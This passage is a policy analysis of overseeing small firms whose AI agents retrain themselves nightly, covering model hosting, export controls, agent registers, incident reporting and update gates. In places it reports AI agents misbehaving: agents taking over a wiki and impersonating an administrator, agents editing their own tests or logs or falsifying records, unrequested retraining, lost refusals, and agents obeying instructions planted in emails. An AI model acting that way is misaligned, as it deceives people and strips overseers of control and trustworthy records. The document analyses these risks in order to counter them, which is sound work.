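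A hosting site could test uploads automatically at modest cost. Asking the firm's model 1,000 questions, with 500 tokens per answer, would generate 500,000 tokens. That might take ten minutes on one data-centre GPU and cost about 50 cents at $3 an hour, plus the cost of judging the answers. Two million such tests would cost about $1 million, and many hosted models are much smaller than the firm's.

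Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. Some people remove refusals deliberately, including for research, and a site that deleted every such model would set a safety standard for much of the world. A milder measure would be to publish the model's score next to the base model's. This would warn people who download an altered model by accident, but it would also help those looking for one without safeguards.

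### Tracing where a model came from

A warning about a faulty base model is useful only if people know which models were built from it. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model and how they changed it, but many do not. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were empty.

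Software can recover some of the missing links between derivatives and their base models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that ranks the model names in a derivative's description by order of appearance. The correct base model was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. Combining this with a method that learns from the known links between models raised the average score from about 0.55 to 0.83, where 1 means the correct model always comes first. Fingerprints in the weights can also reveal a model's origin, but a determined uploader can defeat them.

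Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined what happens over a longer chain of changes. They used a snapshot of 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories and about a million links between models. Starting from models with a visible restriction on use, they checked whether the descendants still showed one. The share that did fell roughly as

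*R*(*h*) = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

where *h* is the number of steps from the original. On this curve, 59% of models still show the restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. By the seventh step, public evidence was too incomplete or ambiguous to settle which restrictions applied to 91% of the models. Python software packages showed no comparable collapse, probably because they name the packages they depend on in a form that machines can read.

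The study measures whether restrictions remain visible, and a model without a visible restriction may be safe. But the same gaps would make it harder to warn people who use a faulty model. If the founders uploaded an adapter every night and named the previous one as its parent, they would create a seven-step chain in a week. Naming the original model each time would make the base easy to find but hide the sequence of updates.

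An adapter is at least easier to trace than a merged model, because nobody can use it without knowing which base it fits.

Xu and colleagues also simulated two rules that a hosting site might adopt. The first, which fills in a missing licence from the parent model, needs almost complete enforcement to make much difference because some chains of models have no documented licence to inherit. The second, which requires uploaders to declare a licence, worked with only moderate enforcement. The declaration form could also ask for the base model and the date of the last safety test. A required declaration seems to offer the most benefit for the least intrusion of any control available to hosting sites, although some uploaders will give false answers.

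### What a cloud company sees

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, as explained in Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The proposal had not become law as of March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

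Export licences for chips already require some customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions for such licences include rigorous identity checks to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. Cloud companies must also promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this condition could stop a cloud company from returning an adapter to a small customer.

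If the founders live in Europe and rent from an American company, the 2024 proposal would require the company to identify them but not to report their training, which is far too small. The company would see an account that rents one GPU for about 65 minutes each night, at $3.25 a night. A student's project or rendering a short animation could produce the same bill, so any compute threshold low enough to flag the founders would flag almost everyone who rents a GPU.

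A managed training service is in a better position to test updates. Services such as Tinker and Replicate take a developer's training examples and do the fine-tuning themselves. They could put a few hundred questions to each new adapter before returning it, much as a hosting site could test uploads. This would give the developer a check on each update that the agent cannot edit. If the training examples include emails from the developer's own customers, the service would not need to read them to run the test, but it would still receive them. Developers who want to keep those emails private therefore have a good reason to train on their own machines.

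### Export controls after publication

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly a government can stop the use of a closed model. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

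*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this episode. It argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still reduce the risks only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places where someone can still withhold something a user needs. An order like the one to Anthropic would have no effect on weights that strangers have already copied.

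The clearest opportunity for control comes before a model's weights are published. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's decisions may matter more to small developers than America's. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) considers the matter undecided, because Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech. An American licensing rule would also face a constitutional difficulty. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include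 free-speech protections regardless.

Chip exports are another possible point of control. The United States still requires licences to export advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips will be used, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. This can slow the training of new large models, but it does much less to limit the adaptation of existing ones. Adapting a published model can cost as little as $200, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, while training a frontier model costs tens of millions.

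Governments can also place controls on services. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* puts more weight on cloud services, programming interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools than on denying chips to rivals. Such controls could reach someone who rents access to an open-weight model too large for their own hardware, but not the founders, whose model fits on a graphics card. American export controls were also never meant to prevent imports, such as an American downloading Chinese weights.

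### Hardware the developer owns

Once the founders have the weights and their own GPU, their nightly loop doesn't pass through the model maker, a hosting site or a cloud company. Hu and Rong describe a Mac Mini running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model as invisible to any system that regulates computing power centrally. A developer who needs more power can turn to markets such as Akash and io.net, where software matches people who have spare GPUs with people who want them. Some related services seal the computation so that even the machine's administrator can't observe it.

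The three variants of the firm still differ in how much they depend on others. The private agent needs little beyond electricity and an email account. The paid service also needs a payment processor, which could cut off its income, as happened indirectly to Civitai's users. But the processor could not tell whether the latest adapter was worse than the previous one. Founders who publish their weights depend on a hosting site, which can test the adapter before strangers download it.

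### Objections to control by intermediaries

Critics of these controls worry about surveillance. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy the core of open access. Supporters can answer that an identity check reveals less than an inspection of training data, and that governments could limit checks to the largest jobs. That is a reasonable defense of checks on large training runs, but it gives little reason to check small developers. Knowing the founders' names would help a customer sue them, but wouldn't show whether their agent still refuses harmful requests.

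Restrictions can also drive people elsewhere. The R Street Institute argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and made American ones look unreliable. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting their makers from reducing foreseeable risks. Hedlin proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. Hedlin and the Tech Policy Press article would both put the cost on makers, who can afford it more easily than a two-person firm and are the only ones able to change the weights before release.

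The remaining concern is the power of a few platforms. A company that hosts two million models can hide someone's work from most people, and Hugging Face's treatment of Xi and Biden suggests that it doesn't always apply its rules evenly. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove content, which helps uploaders object. A site that records a model's origin and publishes test results has less need to delete anything. But if the law made platforms liable for every altered model they host, they would probably delete far more than necessary, and small developers would be the least able to contest the deletions.

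## Registers of agents and reports of incidents

Hosting sites know what people upload, and cloud companies know who rents their GPUs, but neither has a list of the agents now running or of what has gone wrong with them. With a register, an authority could identify who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Incident reports would let an authority or the public find out about problems after they occur. Governments already require some registration and incident reporting, mostly from companies much larger than a two-person firm.

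### Registers that already exist

The main official register is the EU database for high-risk systems. Article 49 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers to register themselves and their system before they launch it for a listed high-risk purpose. Providers who work in a listed area but conclude that their system is not high-risk must register too. The provider enters the data, and most entries will be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*.

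The database is late. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. It is less clear whether the duty to register has also been delayed. The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the section that contains Article 49, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. Read literally, the law already requires a firm with a hiring tool to register in a database that does not exist. The more sensible reading is that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies in December 2027, so there is nothing to register yet.

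The entries will also contain less than legislators first planned. The Commission had proposed to end the registration requirement for systems that providers themselves exempt. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but removed from the public entry the countries where the provider offers the system and the provider's reasons for the exemption. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that removing these details makes it harder to check whether companies classify their systems correctly.

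*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to a larger gap. The database does not link what a system does to its entry, and it leaves out agents without a listed purpose. These agents are probably the majority, and they include the firm's ordinary office agent.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only seven agents had stable identifiers that websites could recognise, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

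The index's inclusion criteria tend to leave out small developers. To be included, an agent needs at least 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that is worth $1 billion or belongs to certain industry lists. The firm could qualify only if its agent became popular. Even then, the index describes agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, and the firm's agent would have changed by the next day.

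Software companies are building registries too, but mainly so that agents can find and authenticate each other. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five of them, including a Microsoft directory in which a business can manage its own agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends that small and medium-sized companies keep an internal agent register, with a named owner, permissions and an incident process for each agent. A company that buys an agent from a small developer could list it in such a register, which would help the company, but no outsider would see the entry.

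### Proposals for identifying agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to link each action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each running copy an identifier with other information attached, such as test results, the system prompt, the external memory and any other agents the copy has created. The memory is useful to include because stored strategies alone can weaken an agent's refusals.

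The most developed design comes from a workshop in August 2026, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe. It works in four steps:

1. The person or company behind an agent registers it with an independent registry.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier, which works like a licence plate. It shows that somebody answers for the agent without showing who.
3. Anyone who deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it is valid, or ask for parts of the agent's profile. The profile lists the underlying model, the tests it has had and what the agent may do.
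4. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can use a legal process to learn who is behind it.

More consequential actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, would require more information. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing technical standards, without any new law. They also want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, because people can copy, split and merge agents.

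*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) goes further and proposes compulsory registration. Anyone trading with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. If the state withdrew the registration, nobody could lawfully deal with the agent, so the register would act as an off-switch. This could be effective against the firm's paid service, which needs customers and a payment processor, but it would do little to an agent that sorts its owner's files at home.

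Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes relying on incentives instead. Basic registration only assigns an identifier. Standard registration also records details such as the agent's function and data access, and gives registrants some legal protection in return. Full registration requires a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. A bond would help where founders have too little money to pay a claim, but their firm may not be able to afford a large bond either.

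Other proposals would give the agent its own legal entity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", an entity that existing state company registries could register and that would publicly link an agent's actions to known humans. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents a similar entity for Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which helped develop the proposal. Argentina's Congress is considering a related bill. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners could use such an entity to move liability onto the agent. Two founders could easily do this by leaving the entity with almost no assets, so it would need a compulsory bond or insurance.

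Downloaded weights are a problem for all of these schemes. Hadfield's separate proposal for a register of frontier models, first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered. Hadfield left this open because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4, but that reason has weakened as open models have grown.

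### What to record about an agent that changes every night

A register could require a new entry for each version of an agent. The firm would then file 365 entries a year. If each took ten minutes, the founders would spend about 61 hours a year on forms.

Developers would probably automate the filing, which would move the burden to the registry. Ten thousand firms filing once a day would submit 3.65 million entries a year. If an official spent five minutes on each, the registry would need about 180 full-time staff to read them. Officials would also learn very little from the entries, because an adapter's file does not show its effects. This count covers only changes to the weights. An agent may also add to its memory hundreds of times a day, and it is unclear which of these changes would count as a new version.

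Registering the update process would suit the firm better. The entry would describe how the agent changes and who is responsible for it, and the founders would file again only after certain events.

| Item | What the firm would enter today | What would require a new filing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | name and version of the 32-billion-parameter model | a different base model |
| Parts that may change | the adapter, every night; the agent's memory | permission to change another part, such as the scaffold's code |
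| Source of training data | 10 million tokens a night from the agent's own work | a new source |
| Tests before an update | none | a test added, weakened or removed; a result below a declared limit |
| Access | customers' email and spreadsheets; can write and run programs | a new kind of access, such as payments |
| Responsible person | one founder, with an address for legal papers | a new person or owner |
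| Unplanned changes | none known | any change the agent makes outside the declared process |

If 10,000 firms each registered once and updated their entries four times a year, they would produce 50,000 filings in the first year. At fifteen minutes per filing, about seven officials could read them all. Customers could also learn from an entry, for example, that an agent retrains itself every night and that nobody tests the result.

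Such an entry describes what the founders intended, which may differ from what the agent has become. An agent could lose most of its refusals over three months without any listed event occurring, unless a test detected the loss, so the row on tests matters most. If the founders declared that the agent refuses at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests, any lower result would require a filing. A founder who declares no tests will never have to report a failed one, so the register should at least make it easy for customers to see that none were declared.

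An investigator would still need to know which version was running on a given day. *IDs for AI Systems* compares an agent's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can lead to the aircraft's maintenance records. Likewise, the firm could keep the nightly record itself and link it to its registry entry. To guard against later tampering, it could send the registry a hash of each adapter, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. A hash reveals nothing about customers, and nobody has to read it unless there is a dispute.

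The agent should not be able to write these records. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might erase or falsify their own histories where record-keeping is weak, and the firm's agent can access the machine that stores its logs. Lessons from software registries also apply. *AgentHub* (2025) recommends signed entries, so that others can verify who published them, and a procedure for withdrawing entries. If the founders publish an adapter and later find that it leaks customer data, withdrawing its entry could warn people who still have copies.

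### Who must report an incident today

The table's time limits for high-risk systems come from the text of the AI Act in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), and those for models with systemic risk come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The last two rows concern general laws on software security and personal data, which also apply to AI products.

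| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Does it reach the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider | deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | **only for a high-risk use**, such as screening applicants |
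| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | the model's provider | similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | no |
| California SB 53 | frontier developers | critical safety incidents | the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | no |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | frontier developers | critical safety incidents | the state | 72 hours | no |
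| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | frontier developers | critical safety incidents | the state | 72 hours | no |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | manufacturers of software and connected devices | flaws that attackers are exploiting; severe security incidents | the national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | **yes, if customers install its software** |
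| EU data protection law | whoever decides how to use the personal data | breaches likely to put people at risk | the data protection authority | 72 hours | **yes, for the paid service** |

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements that companies sell in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties took effect earlier. It has no threshold for compute or revenue. A manufacturer must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, which no AI law requires it to do. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

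Whether the Act covers the firm depends on how customers get the agent. If they install a program from the founders, that program and the online services it needs are a product under the Act. If they only use a website, the Act probably does not cover the service. The Act does not cover the private agent, because the founders supply it to nobody. It also does not cover an adapter they publish for free outside any business.

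The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has the same uncertain starting date as registration, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. Once the duty applies, a business using the system takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields. This could easily happen with a two-person firm, since both people may be away at the same time.

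Nightly training is another difficulty, because the firm's agent may have retrained itself 15 times by the end of the 15 days. The AI Act forbids a provider to investigate an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has told the authorities first. The purpose of this rule clearly requires the founders to stop the loop, or at least to keep the old adapter, even though the rule was not written with automatic training in mind.

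Suppose the firm's agent reveals one customer's accounts to another. The founders have 72 hours to report this if the accounts contain personal data and the leak puts people at risk. If the accounts show only a company's figures, the founders may have to tell only the customers their contracts protect. If a founder notices that the agent has stopped refusing harmful requests but nobody has been harmed yet, none of the laws in the table requires a report.

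### Voluntary reports and the aviation model

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors review each submission. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles. Both depend heavily on press coverage, so they cover famous chatbots better than incidents at small firms, such as leaked invoices. Their counts can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how many agents are running.

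Software security has a better-organised reporting channel. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The flaw gets a public number linked to the affected product and versions. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents they studied had a programme for receiving such reports or paying for them. The method suits flaws in a popular scaffold or base model, which many people share, better than flaws in the firm's adapter, because a version of the adapter may last only a day and only one firm ever runs it. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone report flaws and near misses voluntarily, so a small developer at least has somewhere to send them.

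Aviation has gone furthest in collecting reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for the system and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

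A similar body for AI could accept a report that an adapter had lost its refusals overnight, along with the training method and the test that revealed the loss. Such reports would be valuable because other developers probably use the same methods and the current evidence comes from a few experiments.

The incentive to report would be weaker than in aviation, however, because pilots report partly to protect their licences and the founders have none. The founders are more likely to fear a lawsuit, in which their report could show that they knew about the fault. A law could bar customers from using the report as evidence while leaving them free to demand the logs and adapters behind it. That would encourage reports without depriving people who suffer a loss of the underlying evidence. It would not protect the founders if they reported a fault but kept the agent running.

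### A late disclosure by a large laboratory

Large developers do not always disclose incidents quickly, even though they have more staff and legal advice than two founders. In September 2026 it became public that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. More than three months earlier, on 26 May, some of them had begun to edit under a name that imitated an administrator's, with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident many months before it became public.

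Three months is over six times California's 15-day reporting limit, but OpenAI may not have broken any rule. Misuse of a wiki probably does not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, and OpenAI may also have told an authority in confidence. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore reporting duties. It is better evidence that a narrow duty lets a company decide whether to disclose an incident, even when agents impersonate a real person on somebody else's website.

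### Whether the right people would file

The most common objection is that people who intend harm will not register or report. Hu and Rong add that licensing assumes an operator whom the state can identify, while developers can copy and alter a scaffold faster than any licensing scheme can keep up. They also describe agents that nobody can stop even when the operator is known, because they run on sealed hardware and pay their own bills. Withdrawing such an agent's registration would matter only if the people and companies it deals with checked the register.

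This is a good reason not to expect a register to stop criminals. But most of the harms described so far are accidents, and the founders don't want to hide. A register would help a customer find the founders and might lead them to notice that they have no tests. Checks by banks and chip-rental companies could also make unregistered agents less useful to criminals, although stolen identifiers would weaken these checks, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges.

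Evidence on whether honest people comply is mixed. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The EU database will have the same problem with providers who wrongly conclude that they don't need to register.

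Voluntary requests are not much more effective. Staufer and colleagues gave every company in their index four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The previous year's index had a higher response rate, which they attribute to the academic groups it included. Small developers may therefore be more willing to respond than large ones, at least when they are researchers who risk little by answering.

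The burden on hobbyists is a stronger objection to a general register. Someone who tries a new agent every weekend would have to file constantly or, more likely, would ignore the rule. It would be better to base registration on what an agent can do to other people. An agent that reads only its owner's files would need no entry, but one that handles customers' accounts, moves money or sells its services would, whatever the developer's size. Hadfield and colleagues' tiered identifiers follow this logic. Registration can also be light. Under American rules for recreational drones, an owner pays $5 for three years, and one number covers every drone flown for fun. A hobbyist whose agents need registration could likewise register once, as a person, for all of them.

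On these terms, founders who keep their agent private would usually not have to register, unless they let it make payments to strangers. If they offered it as a paid service, they would file one process entry. If they published an adapter, they would not be running an agent for others, so whoever built an agent from it would have to register and name the adapter as a component.

Regulators also need to be able to use the information they receive. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 EU member states had fully designated the authorities that the AI Act requires. According to Freshfields, an authority must act within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report, which is hard for a new office. Collecting 365 entries a year from each small firm would add to the difficulty.

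Shared templates would reduce the work of filing and reviewing reports. The European Commission has published a draft reporting form for high-risk systems and wants it to match the OECD's common framework. A single form that also satisfied the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law would help small firms even more, since one leak can trigger several reporting deadlines. The form would need fields for the version running at the time of the incident and the date of its last update, because otherwise nobody could group incidents caused by nightly training.

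Hadfield and EDRi disagree about who should see the information. Hadfield wants disclosures about frontier models to go to the government in confidence, so that officials can learn about the technology without exposing trade secrets. EDRi wants entries to be public so that outsiders can catch what an understaffed regulator misses. For the firm, these aims mostly concern different facts. Customers need to know that the agent retrains itself and whether anyone tests it, and neither fact is much of a trade secret. The training examples and detailed logs contain other people's emails, so they should stay with the firm until a court or regulator has a reason to ask for them.

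## Community norms and engineering practice

If the two-person firm registered its agent today, the founders would have to write "none" in the row for tests before an update. The AI Act does not require such tests for an ordinary office agent, but the founders can add them, mostly with methods that software developers already use for other releases.

### What the firm could do

The founders would begin by deciding which parts of the agent may change. They want it to learn, so the adapter and the memory have to change, but the tests, the logs, the training script and the code that labels outgoing emails do not. Because the agent can run programs, a written rule is not enough to protect those files. It should run under a user account that cannot write to them.

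To catch slow drift, they would also keep a fixed reference version, made up of the original weights and the instructions, memory and adapter they first tested. A small adapter for a model of this size takes up perhaps 150 MB, so a year of daily copies fits in about 55 GB.

Permission to train should be separate from permission to deploy. The agent in Irregular's experiment had both, and Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may retrain a model and how developers approve the retrained model. At the firm, the training script could save each new adapter to a folder of candidates. Only a second program, running under an account that the agent can't use, could load a candidate into service.

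Every candidate would then face the same tests: ordinary office tasks, harmful requests, attempts to extract another customer's data, and emails from strangers giving the agent instructions. The founders should check both the average score and which answers changed. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a release process that counts the tasks a new version fixes and the tasks it breaks. One candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, and the process rejected it even though its average score rose.

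Without that gate, the regression rate on web-browsing tasks rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and four bad releases went through instead of none. Part of this difference follows from the method, because Zhang counted regressions on the same tasks the gate uses. The agent changed only its prompts, code and tools, not its weights.

Tests can't catch a problem nobody thought of, so a founder should approve each change to the weights after reading the list of changed answers and a sample of the training examples. Doing this every morning would soon become a formality, so the founders could train and test nightly but release weekly. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a proposal for releasing changes in stages, with a small trial and an independent review before wider release, and criteria for reverting. The founders could try each new adapter on their own email for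 a day. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) can also put a release on hold, which is useful when the results are ambiguous.

Developers should log each change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect. If every entry contains a hash of the previous one, anyone can detect a deleted or reordered entry. Developers should also keep a copy of the log on another machine.

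Finally, the founders should save the instructions, memory and adapter together every night and restore them together, because undoing only a change to the instructions would keep what the agent learned while following them. They would lose some useful memories, but could add back those with a known origin. Tallam argues that developers should review an agent as often as its deepest changing part changes, which for the firm is every night. The automated tests would run that often, but the approval would still be weekly.

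The costs below are rough estimates based on running 2,000 test questions a night. That would take about 20 minutes on a GPU rented at $3 an hour, or about $1 a night, plus any fee for a model that judges the answers.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Hours to set up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit which parts may change | the agent edits its own tests or logs | 8 | 4 hours |
| Keep a fixed reference version | slow drift | 2 | storage only |
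| Separate training from deployment | unrequested retraining goes live | 8 | almost nothing |
| Run the same tests on every candidate | lost refusals, leaked data, broken skills | 80 | 24 hours and $365 |
| Have a founder approve each release | changes that no test covers | 0 | 26 hours |
| Log every change | disputes over which version did what | 4 | 4 hours |
| Restore memory along with instructions and weights | bad lessons survive a rollback | 8 | 8 hours |

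At $75 an hour, this costs about $8,250 to set up and $5,300 a year to run. Two people with paying customers can afford that. Founders who use the agent only at home could limit what it may change, keep the reference version, and save everything together, which would take a little over two days.

### An update gate for credit checks

Akhtyamov proposes a stricter limit for regulated lenders, under which the weights stay frozen and the agent may alter only its scaffold. The October 2026 paper tests this in a simulated credit pipeline. One check flags a case when a name matches a risk category, such as negative press coverage, and the ownership stake is at least 25%. Partway through a stream of 23,000 cases, the supervisor reinterprets the rule, for instance by raising the ownership threshold, and the old check then flags far too many cases.

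One loop proposes small edits to the check. If the gate keeps rejecting them, a second loop proposes replacing the whole check with another from a fixed library. The gate tests every proposal on past cases. Let *b* be the number of errors a proposal fixes, *c* the number of new errors of the same kind, and *n* the number of cases where that kind of error is possible. The estimated improvement is

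*g* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero. The proposal must also break no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

One proposal was to stop treating an official designation as a reason to flag someone. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would also have cleared people the check should flag. It would have gotten 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases the current version got right wrong, so it failed the gate.

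Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 increased errors on cases the gate had not seen. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler rule that accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent work. Under this rule, the same loops made 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. This happened because the simulated analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases. They saw every false alarm but few of the missed cases, so a check that flagged less appeared to make fewer errors.

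The firm's loop could go wrong in the same way. Customers complain at once when the agent refuses a reasonable request, but they may never find out that the agent would follow instructions in a stranger's email. If the scaffold selects training examples by customer satisfaction, the agent may gradually become less careful.

In the hardest setting, the gate blocked the correct replacement in half the runs, and doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this. When the past cases still carried labels from the old rule, the gate rejected every proposal, including the exactly correct one, which it rejected 470 times. People therefore have to update the tests when the right answer changes.

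A fixed tolerance is also risky for a loop that runs all year. Akhtyamov's gated agent never made more than four changes in a run, but the firm could make 52 in a year. If each change broke 0.5% of the answers that were still correct, the agent could lose roughly 23% of its original correct answers without ever failing the second condition. Comparing each candidate with the fixed reference version would reveal the cumulative loss.

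The absence of harmful changes is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, the unseen cases came from the same stream as the cases the gate used, so a change that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. All the data were synthetic, the library contained the right replacement, and no language model was used. The comparison with the ungated loops is more informative.

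Freezing the weights also limits the agent to learning what can be expressed through instructions and a rearrangement of its checks. The firm would have to give up its nightly training. Its agent could still store a customer's preferred invoice format as text, but it could not train itself to write an unfamiliar query language, as Irregular's agent did. The founders would still need tests, because memory alone can weaken an agent's refusals.

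### Documentation and shared tools

These habits become norms when developers expect them of each other and can see who follows them. The model card is the most visible place to show them. Chae and colleagues propose a card for open-weight models that puts "heritage" ahead of benchmark scores. It would name the models a derivative came from, any synthetic training data, and other models whose outputs or feedback shaped it. Founders who publish an adapter should add how many nights it trained, what kind of work it trained on, and how its latest test results compare with those of the reference version. With the tests already in place, this might take an hour per release.

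Current practice falls well short of that. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base model listed for 29.6% of 1.92 million models and training datasets listed for 7.1%, although some models have no base to list. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed 500 cards by hand and found that nearly 68% gave no information about the training data and about 85% left out details of the training process.

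Estimates of how many models come with safety information differ widely. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found a safety-risk assessment for only 9.76% of 97,940 models, and a statement of technical limitations for 16.74%. Their sample extends far beyond the most popular models. The program they used to convert each model's page into standard fields also probably misses some information, since it found a statement of intended use for none of the models. Even a completed field may have no real content. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

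Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and depth of documentation among the top 500 models, so users apparently do not reward thorough documentation much. The researchers suggest that hosting sites could reward it with badges or better placement, but they also warn of "safetywashing", where developers complete forms without making anything safer.

Open-source foundations can encourage these habits, though not easily through licences, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. Foundations can still ask their projects for test results and documentation. The security foundation OWASP already offers a free tool, used by Erfan and colleagues, that scores how complete a model's documentation is.

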